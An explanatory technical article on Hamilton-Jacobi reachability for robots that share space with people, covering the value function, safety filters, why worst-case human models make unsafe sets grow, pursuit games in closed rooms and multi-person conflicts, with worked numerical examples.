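# Overcautious robots: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability when the human is treated as a worst-case disturbance

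## What does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability compute, and how does the human enter it?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory that computes every state from which a machine can still avoid harm, and the control action that avoids it. An engineer supplies a model of how the system moves and a description of what counts as harm. The computation assumes the worst case for some outside influence, which may be wind, an error in the model or a hostile pilot. The method is named after William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi, whose nineteenth-century mechanics supplied the underlying equation. The version with an opponent is also named after Rufus Isaacs, who worked out the mathematics of pursuit games in the 1950s. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists automatic landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for many vehicles at once among its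 uses.

When a robot shares a road or a room with people, the analysis treats a person as the opponent. The robot cannot know what the person will do next, so the analysis assumes they will do the most harmful thing they physically can. This gives a very strong safety guarantee, but a robot that treats every passer-by as trying to collide with it can run out of acceptable moves and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Much recent research is about how far a robot can relax the assumption and what it gives up by doing so.

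*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) explains that a robot can be clear of an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it, because it is moving too fast or pointing the wrong way. Braking when the person gets too close would take less computation, but it fails in these cases because distance alone doesn't determine whether the robot can still avoid a collision.

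### One robot and one person

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that fixes how it can move from now on. For a car these might be position, heading and speed. The *controls* are what each party can choose at an instant, such as acceleration and turning rate, and the *dynamics* are the rule that turns state and controls into motion:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$$

Here $x$ is the joint state of robot and person, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, $u$ is the robot's control and $d$ is the person's. The letter $d$ stands for "disturbance", a variable engineers first used for gusts of wind. The person's control must lie in a set $\mathcal{D}$, the *human action bound*. In the *full worst case*, $\mathcal{D}$ contains every physically possible control.

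A collision depends only on where the robot and the human are relative to each other, so engineers usually subtract one position from the other and work with a *relative state*, which needs fewer numbers. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot car and a human-driven car with seven numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading, and four for the speeds and the robot's rate of turn.

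Finally, the computation needs a *failure set*, the states that count as harm, usually those in which the robot and the human are closer than some collision radius. The function $\ell(x)$ gives the signed distance to this set, positive outside it and zero or negative inside.

A robot moving towards a person in a corridor is an example simple enough to solve by hand. The robot's speed is $v$, and the gap between them is $g$. The person walks at velocity $d$, positive towards the robot and negative away from it, with $|d| \le w$. The robot controls its acceleration $u$, with $|u| \le a$. Then $\dot{g} = -v - d$ and $\dot{v} = u$. Failure means a gap of $r$ or less, so $\ell = g - r$.

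### The game

"Will they collide?" has a yes-or-no answer, which is awkward to compute with. Bansal and colleagues describe the standard way round this, which is to ask how close the two will come. Score each possible encounter by the smallest value that $\ell$ takes along it. If the score is zero or less, a collision happened at some moment, even if the two moved apart afterwards. The robot picks its controls to make the score large and the person picks theirs to make it small. What one gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game. Its outcome under best play on both sides is the *value function*:

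$$V(x,t) = \inf_{d(\cdot)} \, \sup_{u(\cdot)} \, \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell(x(\tau))$$

In practice, inf and sup mean minimum and maximum, $T$ is the end of the time horizon, and $x(\tau)$ is the state at a later time $\tau$. Starting from $x$ at time $t$, the robot can guarantee that it will come no closer to failure than $V$.

Nobody can search through every possible future one at a time. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the solution of a single partial differential equation yields the whole set of dangerous states. The form now in common use, which Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, set out, is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

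$$\min\left\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla V),\;\; \ell(x) - V(x,t) \right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x)$$

$$H(x, \nabla V) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \, \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ measures how $V$ changes with small changes in each state variable. Its dot product with the velocity $f$ is the rate at which the current motion raises or lowers the safety margin. The Hamiltonian $H$ is that rate when the robot picks the best control in its set $\mathcal{U}$ and the person picks the worst in theirs.

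The two terms inside the braces cover two cases. $V$ can never exceed $\ell$, since the smallest future distance is at most the present one. Where $V$ is below $\ell$, the closest approach is still to come, so the first term must be zero and the margin stays constant as long as both sides play perfectly. Where $V$ equals $\ell$, the closest approach is happening now, and best play by the robot will not make things worse. At the final time no future is left, so $V$ equals $\ell$, and a solver starts there and works backwards. Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the same set with a slightly different equation. They let the pursuer freeze the motion, so that the evader could not enter the failure set and leave it again before the final time.

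In the corridor the answer comes out in closed form. Assume the robot has room to retreat and can reverse at least as fast as the person walks. Once the horizon is long enough for the robot to match the person's pace,

$$V = g - r - \frac{(v+w)^2}{2a}$$

for any robot not already backing away faster than $w$. The last term is the ground lost while the robot brakes and gets up to speed in reverse. The reader can check the inequality directly. $V$ no longer depends on time, its slope in $g$ is 1 and its slope in $v$ is $-(v+w)/a$. The worst person walks forward at $w$, the best robot brakes at $a$, and $H = -(v+w) + (v+w) = 0$.

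### What the sign of the value gives the robot

States with $V \le 0$ make up the *unsafe set*, where some human behaviour can force a failure within the horizon whatever the robot does. Researchers call this set the backward reachable tube ("tube" because failure at any moment counts, not only at the end). States with $V > 0$ make up the *safe set*. If the robot in the corridor moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², the person can move at 2 m/s, and the collision radius is 0.5 m, then the robot is safe only if the gap exceeds 2.75 m. At a gap of 2 m there has been no collision, but a determined person could already force one.

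The same calculation gives the robot's best avoiding action, the control that achieves the maximum in $H$:

$$u^*(x,t) = \arg\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \, \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

In the corridor, $V$ falls as $v$ rises, so $u^* = -a$, which means full braking and then full reverse. When a control enters the dynamics linearly, its best value is nearly always at one end of its range, such as maximum braking or full steering lock.

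A robot that drove like this all the time would be useless. Engineers put the value function inside a *safety filter*, which lets an ordinary planner drive and overrides it only when necessary. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks whether the planner's action keeps the system safe, a fallback controller, and a rule for when to intervene. In the simplest version, the monitor looks up $V$, and the filter switches to $u^*$ when $V$ falls to zero, or in practice to a small positive buffer. The solver computes $V$ in advance and stores it as a table, so the check takes almost no time on the road.

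Switching interferes as rarely as possible, but it does so abruptly. Wang and colleagues note that the controls chatter when the planner keeps pushing towards the boundary. Leung and colleagues tried a gentler rule on a full-size experimental car at Stanford. Near the boundary, their controller considered only actions that would not lower $V$ against the worst human response, and chose the one that best followed the planned path. The car had to swap lanes with a virtual car that a person drove by joystick, sometimes straight at the real one. The gentler rule was almost as safe as switching, measured by how far and how long $V$ went negative, and the forces on the passengers were almost as low as with no filter.

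### Who moves first

In $\max_u \min_d$, the robot commits to a control at every instant and the person then responds to it. In the formal version, though, the person goes first by announcing a *strategy*, a rule for responding to whatever the robot does. The rule can use the robot's controls up to and including the present moment, but not later ones. The robot then chooses its controls knowing the rule.

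Hamilton-Jacobi reachability lets the person respond to the robot's motor commands in real time, although no actual pedestrian can read them. Bansal and colleagues point out that one of the person's possible actions will happen to be the worst reply to the robot's choice, and a safety guarantee has to cover that action. Mitchell and colleagues also had a practical reason for giving the person the advantage. Doing so can only enlarge the unsafe set, and they preferred to err in that direction.

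For most vehicle models the order makes no difference. Suppose the dynamics split into separate pieces,

$$f(x,u,d) = f_0(x) + f_1(x,u) + f_2(x,d)$$

Then $\nabla V \cdot f$ is a sum in which one term contains only $u$ and another only $d$. The robot maximises its term and the person minimises theirs, and neither needs to know what the other picked. The corridor example has this form, and so does the two-car example in the Intent Lab's *FAQs*, a help page from a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University. In the two-car example, each driver's acceleration and turning rate enter as separate terms.

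The order in which the robot and the person choose matters when their controls multiply. If the margin changed at the rate $u \times d$ and each side could choose only $+1$ or $-1$, whoever chose second would always win. According to the CMU Intent Lab, the person's small advantage from choosing second makes the unsafe set slightly larger in such cases. This adds little caution compared with the size of $\mathcal{D}$.

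### Keeping clear of everywhere the person could be

An older and simpler way to plan around people is to compute the *forward reachable set*, all the places a person could get to within a given time, and keep the robot out of it. This calculation ignores the robot's reactions, and Leung and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a driving example.

Suppose a robot car and a human-driven car travel side by side in neighbouring lanes. Within a few seconds the human-driven car could pull ahead, fall behind, stay in its lane or enter the robot's lane, and the forward reachable set covers all of these positions. The robot must find one path that avoids the whole set. If it looks more than a moment ahead, there may be no such path, even though the human-driven car will be in only one of those positions. Users of the method therefore keep the horizon short and recompute often.

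The backward calculation assumes the robot can react to the human car, for example by swerving when it swerves. A relative position is unsafe only if the robot's reaction would come too late. The resulting unsafe set is much smaller and has a sensible shape. It lies behind the human car, which might brake hard, when the robot is faster, and in front of the human car when the human is faster.

Forward planning requires a single plan that works against every human behaviour, whereas the backward set requires only that the robot have a response that works for each behaviour. In the corridor the two give the same result, because the person has only one harmful action and the robot learns nothing by waiting. The results differ as soon as the person could go left or right.

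Backward reachability is the less cautious of the two worst-case methods, and in some settings it raises few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on about 1,600 examples of high-altitude traffic from the Oakland control centre, treating one aircraft in each pair as a pursuer and taking speeds and turning limits from flight data. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. But aircraft at cruising height have miles of room. For driving, *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) found that guarding against every control the human could execute makes the filter intervene so often that the robot struggles to make progress.

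### The guarantee and its conditions

If the system starts in the safe set and the robot applies $u^*$ whenever the state reaches the boundary, no human behaviour within the action bound $\mathcal{D}$ can force a failure within the horizon. This assumes correct dynamics, perfect sensing and an exact solution. The guarantee involves no probabilities, and it holds even if the person is distracted, drunk or malicious, as long as their controls stay in $\mathcal{D}$.

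This extends beyond a fixed horizon only if the unsafe set stops growing as the horizon lengthens. Leung and colleagues ensured this by giving both cars the same limits on power, steering and grip, which they admit is a strong assumption about real traffic.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the link between the sign of $V$ and the two sets needs a condition that the 2005 paper left out. For any fixed robot control, the velocities that the person can produce must form a convex set, meaning one with no gaps or dents. In their counterexample, the opponent can push only at $+1$ or $-1$, and the failure set is a single point. The equation gives $V = 0$ at a state from which the robot can in fact escape, by waiting for the opponent's push to cause some drift and then adding to it. Human accelerations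 and turning rates come from continuous ranges, so ordinary vehicle models meet this condition, and Hirsch and colleagues tell practitioners not to worry. They also require the failure set to include its boundary.

The physical conditions are harder to meet. In the Stanford trials, $V$ fell below zero for a time under every controller, including the two that in theory keep it positive. Leung and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the model and the real car. In some faster runs, the car also swerved completely out of its lane. This didn't violate the guarantee, because the failure set covered only collisions with the other car, not the edge of the road. They later added a virtual wall.

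No real robot senses perfectly. Paudel and Borquez give two reasons why a safety filter that runs on an estimated state is unsound. The true state may already be inside the unsafe set when the estimate reaches the boundary, and the estimation error keeps changing, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it a second later. They add the uncertainty to the state and treat surprising measurements as another opponent. This nearly eliminated the collisions in simulation, but it gives only a probability of safety at each instant, which is a weaker guarantee.

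Standard solvers for the exact solution store $V$ on a grid covering all the states, and the number of grid points multiplies with each dimension added to the state. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could handle three dimensions interactively, and four or five slowly. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six today. Leung and colleagues solved a seven-dimensional problem, which took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor, even with only 13 points along the 30 metres of relative position in the direction of travel, or one every two and a half metres. Grid errors can make $V$ too high or too low, so a coarse grid may label an unsafe state safe. In a three-dimensional test with a known answer, Mitchell and colleagues found a maximum error of about one grid cell. On Leung and colleagues' grid, an error of one cell in the direction of travel would be about half the length of a car,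 which is large enough to matter a great deal.

Neural networks can approximate $V$ without a grid. The best-known method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the variational inequality at randomly chosen states, and Derajić used a related approach for systems with up to 13 state variables. Wang and colleagues note that such a network carries no guarantee until someone verifies it separately. They tested a DeepReach-style network on a five-dimensional car model with no human in it, which was small enough to check against a fine grid solution. The measured rate was 0.00% for unsafe states labelled safe and 0.21% for safe states labelled unsafe. A network trained by reinforcement learning mislabelled unsafe states as safe 1.45% of the time. Even so, 0.4% of the runs that used the DeepReach-style network as a filter ended in a collision. The larger problems for which people want neural solvers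 have no grid solution to compare against.

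## Why does the unsafe set grow, and when is no safe state left?

Widening the bound on human actions, or requiring safety over a longer horizon, can add states to the unsafe set but never remove them. How much the set grows depends on whether the robot or the human is faster, which of them can accelerate harder, whether there are walls, and how many people are nearby. In some ordinary settings, it grows until no safe state is left.

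### More actions or more time can only add unsafe states

The proof is short once the definition of the unsafe set has its quantifiers showing, roughly as Hirsch and colleagues write it. Start the clock at zero, let the horizon last $T$ seconds, and let $\Gamma_{\mathcal{D}}$ be the strategies open to a person whose controls lie in $\mathcal{D}$. Then

$$\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D},T) = \{\, x \;:\; \exists\, \gamma \in \Gamma_{\mathcal{D}} \;\; \forall\, u(\cdot) \;\; \exists\, \tau \in [0,T] \;\text{ with }\; \ell(x(\tau)) \le 0 \,\}$$

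In words, a state is unsafe if the person has at least one strategy that produces a failure in time, whatever the robot does.

Suppose $x$ is unsafe for the bound $\mathcal{D}$, and a larger bound $\mathcal{D}'$ contains $\mathcal{D}$. The strategy that made $x$ unsafe uses only controls in $\mathcal{D}$, and all of those are in $\mathcal{D}'$ as well. The person can still play it, so $x$ is unsafe for $\mathcal{D}'$. Now keep the bound and lengthen the horizon from $T$ to $T'$. The person plays the same strategy up to $T$ and does anything at all afterwards. The failure has already happened, so $x$ is unsafe for $T'$ too. That is the whole argument. (The robot's controls sit behind "for all" instead of "there exists", so better brakes on the robot work the other way and can only shrink the set.)

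The equation shows the same thing. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, writes the version with the frozen motion as

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\left[\,0,\; H(x,\nabla V)\,\right] = 0$$

The bracket is never positive, so $V$ cannot increase as the solver steps backwards in time and the horizon lengthens. $H$ contains a minimum over $\mathcal{D}$, which cannot increase when elements are added to $\mathcal{D}$.

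The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. The unsafe set may not grow at all, or it may grow and then stop. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, a 2026 paper on when a filter should step in, relies on the unsafe set typically no longer expanding after some time. The states still outside it then form the maximal robust safe set, which *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) defines as the states from which the robot can avoid failure for all time despite any disturbance within the bound. The proof does not guarantee that this set contains any states.

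### A faster person on open ground

In the simplest case, a robot and a person move on an unlimited flat floor, and each can change speed and direction instantly. The robot's top speed is $v_R$, the person's is $v_H$, and they collide if they come within a distance $R$ of each other.

If the robot runs directly away, the distance between them shrinks no faster than $v_H - v_R$. If the person runs directly at the robot, it shrinks at least that fast whatever the robot does. Neither side can improve on this, so the unsafe set is a disc around the person with radius

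$$R + \max(0,\, v_H - v_R)\,T$$

With a collision radius of 0.5 m, a robot that can move at 1 m/s and a horizon of 5 seconds, the unsafe radius is 0.5 m if the person can move at no more than 1 m/s, the same as the collision radius. If the person can walk at up to 1.5 m/s, it is 3 m. The full worst case has to include running, and at 5 m/s the radius is 20.5 m, which is more distance than most indoor spaces allow. When the person is faster than the robot, doubling the horizon doubles the part of the radius beyond 0.5 m, and with no time limit every state is unsafe.

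Here, raising the bound on the person's speed doesn't enlarge the unsafe set until the bound exceeds the robot's own top speed. Beyond that, each extra metre per second extends the set by $T$ metres. This is why Leung and colleagues gave their two cars equal limits. When the human has the advantage, they suggest choosing a time horizon that suits the interaction and accepting a guarantee that lasts only that long.

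### Braking against accelerating

Real vehicles can't change velocity instantly, so the unsafe set grows long before the human can outmaneuver the robot. Suppose the robot and the human are on a line and the gap between them shrinks at speed $w$. (In the corridor example, $w$ was the person's top speed alone.) The robot can accelerate at up to $a_R$ and the human at up to $a_H$.

The robot accelerates away as hard as it can and the worst human accelerates towards it as hard as they can. The closing speed after $t$ seconds is $w - (a_R - a_H)t$, and the ground lost by then is

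$$w\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_R - a_H)\,t^2$$

If $a_R > a_H$, the gap stops shrinking at $t = w/(a_R - a_H)$. Putting that time into the expression gives the gap the robot needs beyond $R$:

$$\frac{w^2}{2\,(a_R - a_H)}$$

Setting $a_H = 0$ gives the corridor result again. The values below are for a closing speed of 10 m/s and a robot that can brake at 8 m/s², about what a car achieves in hard braking on a dry road.

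| Human acceleration bound (m/s²) | Gap needed beyond R, no time limit | Time until the gap stops shrinking | Gap needed beyond R, 3 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 m | 1.25 s | 6.25 m |
| 4 | 12.5 m | 2.5 s | 12.5 m |
| 6 | 25 m | 5 s | 21 m |
| 7.5 | 100 m | 20 s | 27.75 m |
| 8 | unbounded | never | 30 m |

The gap grows most near the top of the range. Raising the bound from 0 to 4 m/s² adds about 6 m, while the last 0.5 m/s² takes the gap from 100 m to infinity. Lowering the bound by only a fifth, from 7.5 to 6 m/s², removes three quarters of the gap.

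The last two rows also show that leaving out a speed limit can produce an enormous unsafe set that has nothing to do with how people drive. A human who accelerates at 7.5 m/s² for 20 seconds gains 150 m/s, which no car on a road can do, but the formula allows it. Suppose instead that neither car can exceed 12 m/s, the top of the speed range on Leung and colleagues' grid, and that a human at that limit comes up behind a robot doing 2 m/s. Because the human can't go any faster, the robot matches their speed in 1.25 seconds and the gap shrinks by 6.25 m for every value of $a_H$ in the table.

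A short horizon only hides the problem. With $a_H = 8$ and a 3-second horizon, the robot is on the boundary at a gap of 30 m beyond $R$. It then takes the best avoiding action for one second, but the human matches it, so they are still closing at 10 m/s and the gap is now 20 m. If the filter starts a new 3-second horizon at this point, as filters that recompute do, it again requires 30 m, which puts the robot deep inside the unsafe set. The original guarantee of no collision in the first three seconds still holds, but the filter can't guarantee another three seconds from this point.

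### Two aircraft that can't turn on the spot

Turning limits matter as much as acceleration. The standard test problem for turning limits is the game of two identical cars. Each car has a position and heading in a plane, moves forward at a fixed speed and controls only how fast it turns. One tries to get within a set distance of the other, as in Mitchell and colleagues' air-traffic test.

In lecture slides by Mitchell (2004), both aircraft fly at speed 5 and turn at a rate of at most 1 in either direction, and they collide if they come within 5 of each other. The tightest circle either can fly also has a radius of 5. These values have no units, but a natural reading is that distances are in nautical miles and times in minutes. The aircraft then fly at 300 knots, turn at just under one degree per second, and must stay five nautical miles apart, which is the separation that air traffic controllers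 enforce.

Neither vehicle can stop, so the robot lacks its usual last resort. The unsafe set still stops growing after a finite time because the two vehicles are equally fast and agile. It reaches many miles ahead of the aircraft but hardly at all behind it, since a pursuer behind it can't close the distance. The set has an awkward shape, with dents and sharp edges, but *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) gives a mostly explicit formula for its surface, which can be used to check new solvers.

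The real cars at Stanford were slightly less evenly matched. To save a state variable, Leung and colleagues let the human car change the curvature of its path instantly, which the robot car could not do. This advantage was brief, and the unsafe set still stopped growing, but it became wide. When the two cars drove side by side at 8 m/s, each in its own lane, the value was only about 0.5 m. In simulation, the robot car swerved when the human car was merely a little off centre in its lane. A safety buffer above 0.5 m would have stopped the robot from swapping lanes at all, even if the human was equally keen to avoid a crash.

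### A closed room

Everything so far took place in the open, where an equally fast person poses no lasting threat. Walls change that completely.

Mathematicians have known the problem since at least the 1930s as the lion and the man. Both are points in a closed disc and both have the same top speed. Can the lion catch the man? Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009), in *Lion and Man*, tell the history. For years the accepted answer was yes: the lion should stay on the line from the centre of the disc to the man. If the man keeps to the edge, the lion catches him in the time he takes to run a quarter of the circle. In 1952 Abram Besicovitch showed that the man should not keep to the edge. He should run in short straight bursts of length $1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \dots$, each at right angles to his own radius and away from the lion's side. His distance $r$ from the centre then obeys

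$$r_{i+1}^2 = r_i^2 + \frac{1}{i^2}$$

The bursts add up to an infinite running time, but the squares of their lengths add up to a finite number, so on a suitable scale the man never reaches the wall and the lion never catches him.

This would be enough for a robot that was a single point, but a robot with a body needs to keep some positive distance, and the man can't do that. *Shy couplings, CAT(0) spaces, and the lion and man*, a 2010 probability paper, proves that a lion who always runs straight at the man comes within any chosen distance of him, wherever the two start, before a time that depends only on that distance and the size of the domain. The theorem covers bounded CAT(0) domains with reasonably regular edges, the simplest example being a disc. CAT(0) means that triangles in the domain are no fatter than triangles on a flat sheet.

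For a flat convex room the idea fits in a few lines. Let $B$ be the longest straight line that fits in the room, $v$ the top speed of both, $L$ the distance between them, $s \le v$ the robot's current speed, and $\alpha$ the angle between the robot's motion and the line from the person to the robot. The person runs straight at the robot, so

$$\dot{L} = -(v - s\cos\alpha)$$

The distance never grows, and it holds steady only while the robot runs directly away at full speed. But in a room nobody can run straight for long. If the person covered a distance of $2B$ while turning through less than a right angle in total, they would end up more than $B$ from where they began, which is outside the room. So they must turn by at least a right angle in every such stretch. The person's heading turns only because the robot moves sideways, at the rate $s\sin\alpha/L$. If $L$ stays above $R$, the robot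 has to move sideways by at least $\pi R/2$ per stretch, and sideways movement is movement not spent running away. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) turns this into a loss of at least $\pi^2R^2/16B$ each time. Since $L$ was at most $B$ to begin with, contact comes within

$$\frac{32\,B^3}{\pi^2 R^2 v}$$

seconds. The infinite-horizon safe set of a robot in a closed convex room with one equally fast person is therefore empty. It makes no difference where the robot starts or how large the room is.

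*Total curvature and simple pursuit on domains of curvature bounded above* (2009) proves that when players move in steps on a complete CAT(0) domain, the pursuer always wins if and only if the domain is compact. For a floor plan, this means that it is bounded and includes its edges. A domain that isn't compact, such as open ground, contains an endless straight path, and the evader can run along it and keep a constant distance from the pursuer. *Lion and Man Game in Compact Spaces* (2016) extends the capture result to a broader class of compact spaces.

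This is less of a problem for robots for two reasons. First, the time limit in the flat-room argument is long, about three and a half hours for a room 10 m across, a speed of 1 m/s and a collision radius of 0.5 m. The argument is crude, and Bollobás and colleagues point to sharper estimates, but a filter that looks a few seconds ahead will still classify most of the room as safe. Second, a single obstacle can create many safe states in a room that would otherwise have none. If the room has a large round pillar, the robot can stay against it on the far side from the person. The person is never closer to the pillar's centre than the robot is, so they can't get round it any faster.

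Steering limits make it harder for the robot to escape. According to Bollobás and colleagues, Hallard Croft proved that the lion catches the man outright if the man's path has bounded curvature, meaning there is a limit to how sharply he can turn. Most wheeled robots with steered axles have this limit.

### More than one person

A second person can do the work of a wall. Put a robot on a line with one person on each side, at gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$, and let all three have the same top speed $v$. Against either person alone the robot is safe at any gap above $R$, because it can always back away. Against both it has nowhere to go. If both walk towards it, $g_1 + g_2$ shrinks at $2v$ whatever the robot does, and the state is unsafe as soon as

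$$g_1 + g_2 \le 2R + 2vT$$

With gaps of 5 m on each side, a top speed of 1.5 m/s and a collision radius of 0.5 m, the two people can force a collision within 3 seconds. Separate calculations for each person would give the robot a comfortable margin of 4.5 m from each. A faster robot would do no better, because the combined rate at which the two gaps close doesn't depend on the robot's speed.

Researchers call such states, which lie in the safe set of every pair but outside the safe set of the whole group, a leaky corner. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three air taxis that can't fly slower than 60 knots or turn faster than 0.1 radians per second. Two of them, both flying at 110 knots, meet about 1.3 km apart, and their filters steer them past each other. When the third joins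 at 60 knots, every pair is still in its pairwise safe set, but the aircraft come closer than the safety distance. The constraints conflict even though all three aircraft are cooperating to avoid a collision.

*Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, a 2016 paper on cooperating vehicles, makes the same point about control. Once a vehicle is in potential conflict with more than one other, the best avoiding action for each pair can't guarantee safety. The paper adds a higher-level program that decides which vehicle avoids which, and this restores the guarantee for three vehicles but not for more. The program needs vehicles that will follow its assignments, so a robot moving among strangers can't use it.

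*Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) applies the gentler rule from the Stanford trials to a robot car avoiding several other cars at once. The robot looks for a control that doesn't lower the value for any car close to the boundary. If no such control exists, the theory offers no alternative. In the example on the line, avoiding one person requires full speed to the right and avoiding the other requires full speed to the left, so no control satisfies both.

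The correct calculation is a joint game, in which a single opponent controls all the people and a collision with any of them counts as failure. Its unsafe set contains every pairwise unsafe set, because adding people gives the opponent more strategies and more ways to cause a collision. So pairwise analysis is not cautious enough, and correcting it makes the robot more cautious still. The joint game also oddly treats strangers on a pavement as a coordinated team.

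Analysing several humans together usually takes too much computation. Leung and colleagues' 70-hour calculation covered only one human car. A second car would add four state variables for its relative position, heading and speed. With the same grid spacing, the grid would have 13,689 times as many points, and at the same speed per point the calculation would take more than a century. Choi and colleagues write that finding the leaky corners without redoing the whole analysis is an open problem. Instead, they give a sufficient condition for a robot to be free of conflict: at most one neighbour is close enough to force a collision by hostile behaviour, and that neighbour cooperates. The condition does not rule out conflicts among the neighbours.

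### Separating the sources of caution

People who call worst-case analysis too cautious may be objecting to different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others. In the line example, we can change one thing at a time, starting with a closing speed of 10 m/s, maximum accelerations of 8 m/s² for the robot and 6 m/s² for the human, and no time limit.

| What changes | Gap needed beyond R |
|---|---|
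| Nothing | 25 m |
| The bound on human acceleration drops from 6 to 4 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| The bound stays at 6, but the human uses it to avoid the collision | 3.6 m |
| The horizon is 2 s | 16 m |
| There is a wall behind the robot | no gap is enough |
| A second person approaches from behind the robot | no gap is enough |

The needed gap shrinks most when we change the assumption about what the person wants. The first and third rows have the same physical limits, but their needed gaps differ by a factor of seven. Almost nobody on a road is trying to crash. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary interactions between vehicles are not pursuit and evasion, and that a realistic driver means no harm but may crash anyway. They still use the backward set first to rule out harmless encounters,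 then estimate the probability of collision for the rest.

It would be a mistake to assume a helpful human instead of a hostile one. The 3.6 m figure is safe only if the human sees the robot and brakes at once, and a filter exists for the people who don't. A distracted driver who holds a steady speed needs 6.25 m, and one who speeds up a little needs more. Most of the useful assumptions lie between the helpful and hostile extremes, and an engineer can adopt one by shrinking the bound on the human's actions, without claiming anything about motives.

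The size of the unsafe set depends on how fast the human's input can change, as well as how large it can be. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the worst-case treatment allows the opponent's input to jump from one extreme to the other at any instant, which they say may be excessive for quantities that change slowly or not at all. A pedestrian's top speed and a driver's style are two such quantities. The Stanford car swerved for a similar reason, since the model allowed the human car to bend its path faster than any driver could.

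A smaller bound on the human's motion does little to offset the effects of confinement or the number of people. On the line with a wall, even a very slow person eventually reaches the robot, so with no time limit, lowering the human's top speed delays the collision but adds no safe states. A shorter horizon does help, though it has the difficulty about renewal already described. A bound that rules out persistent approach also helps.

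Another source is that the analysis guards against the same set of human actions for the whole horizon, even though the robot keeps watching and can often tell within a second or two whether the person means to turn left or right. The line can't show this because the person there has only one harmful action.

### What a filter does when little or nothing is safe

A safety filter leaves the planner in control only where the value is positive, so when the safe set is small, the planner has control in few places. The robot with the 20.5 m unsafe radius could carry out its task only in a very large hall, more than 20.5 m from the nearest person. When the safe set is empty, the planner never gets control. This permanent override doesn't guarantee safety either, because the guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside the safe set.

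The robot's behavior then depends on its fallback controller. The optimal avoiding action $u^*$ usually keeps the robot moving, and on open ground it drives the robot away from the person for as long as they might give chase. Many practical fallbacks brake to a stop instead, which is the plainest form of the freezing robot problem. A stopped robot is still unsafe by the filter's own standard, because a hostile person can walk into it. Designers choose stopping because a collision does less harm and is easier to excuse when the robot is stationary, but a failure set defined by distance alone doesn't account for either factor.

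In the closed room, even $u^*$ doesn't help the robot. The person can get as close as they like from any starting point, so the infinite-horizon value is $-R$ everywhere and $\nabla V = 0$. Every control then scores equally in the formula for $u^*$, so running towards the person ranks as high as running away. A finite horizon restores the gradient, because the robot can delay the collision longer from some states than from others.

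Leung and colleagues saw a milder case, in which the car had a little room left. In a simulated test, their robot car had a human-driven car on one side and a virtual wall on the other, and each had its own reachability constraint. The robot car braked almost to a standstill and then steered to its limit of 18 degrees. They explain that a reachability constraint does nothing until the last possible moment and then assumes that the car will react as hard as it can. The drive was smoother when they planned around the wall in advance and used reachability only for the human.

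They also had to handle cases where no control met all the constraints. They added a slack variable with a heavy penalty, which lets the controller break the safety constraint when necessary. This keeps the car moving and always yields some command, but the safety constraint is no longer a strict requirement.

For crowded roads, they also accept that guaranteeing absolute safety may be unrealistic. They propose keeping the value function as a cost inside the unsafe set, but changing what it measures there. If the collision score depended on kinetic energy as well as overlap, a robot with no safe option left would choose a slower crash or a glancing blow.

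## Can a fixed, better-chosen worst case avoid the overcaution?

The simplest remedy is to keep the full worst case and change how the robot acts on it. Leung and colleagues defend the backward unsafe set because it already assumes the robot will swerve when the human does. They attribute much of the problem to filters that switch abruptly to the best avoiding action. The car then ignores the planner's intended path, even if many milder actions would also have kept it safe.

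### The same unsafe set with a gentler controller

The gentler rule from the Stanford trials restricts the car, near the boundary, to controls that don't lower $V$ against the worst human response:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(x) = \{\, u \in \mathcal{U} \;:\; \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge 0 \,\}$$

The planner sent a new path about three times a second. A tracking controller solved a small optimisation problem 100 times a second to choose the steering angle and tyre force. It aimed to follow the path and change the controls smoothly while respecting the limits of grip and stability. While $V$ stayed above 0.05, or 5 cm of clearance in the worst case, the optimisation problem had no term for the human car. Below that, the controller looked up $\nabla V$ in the stored table and added $u \in \mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}$ as a constraint.

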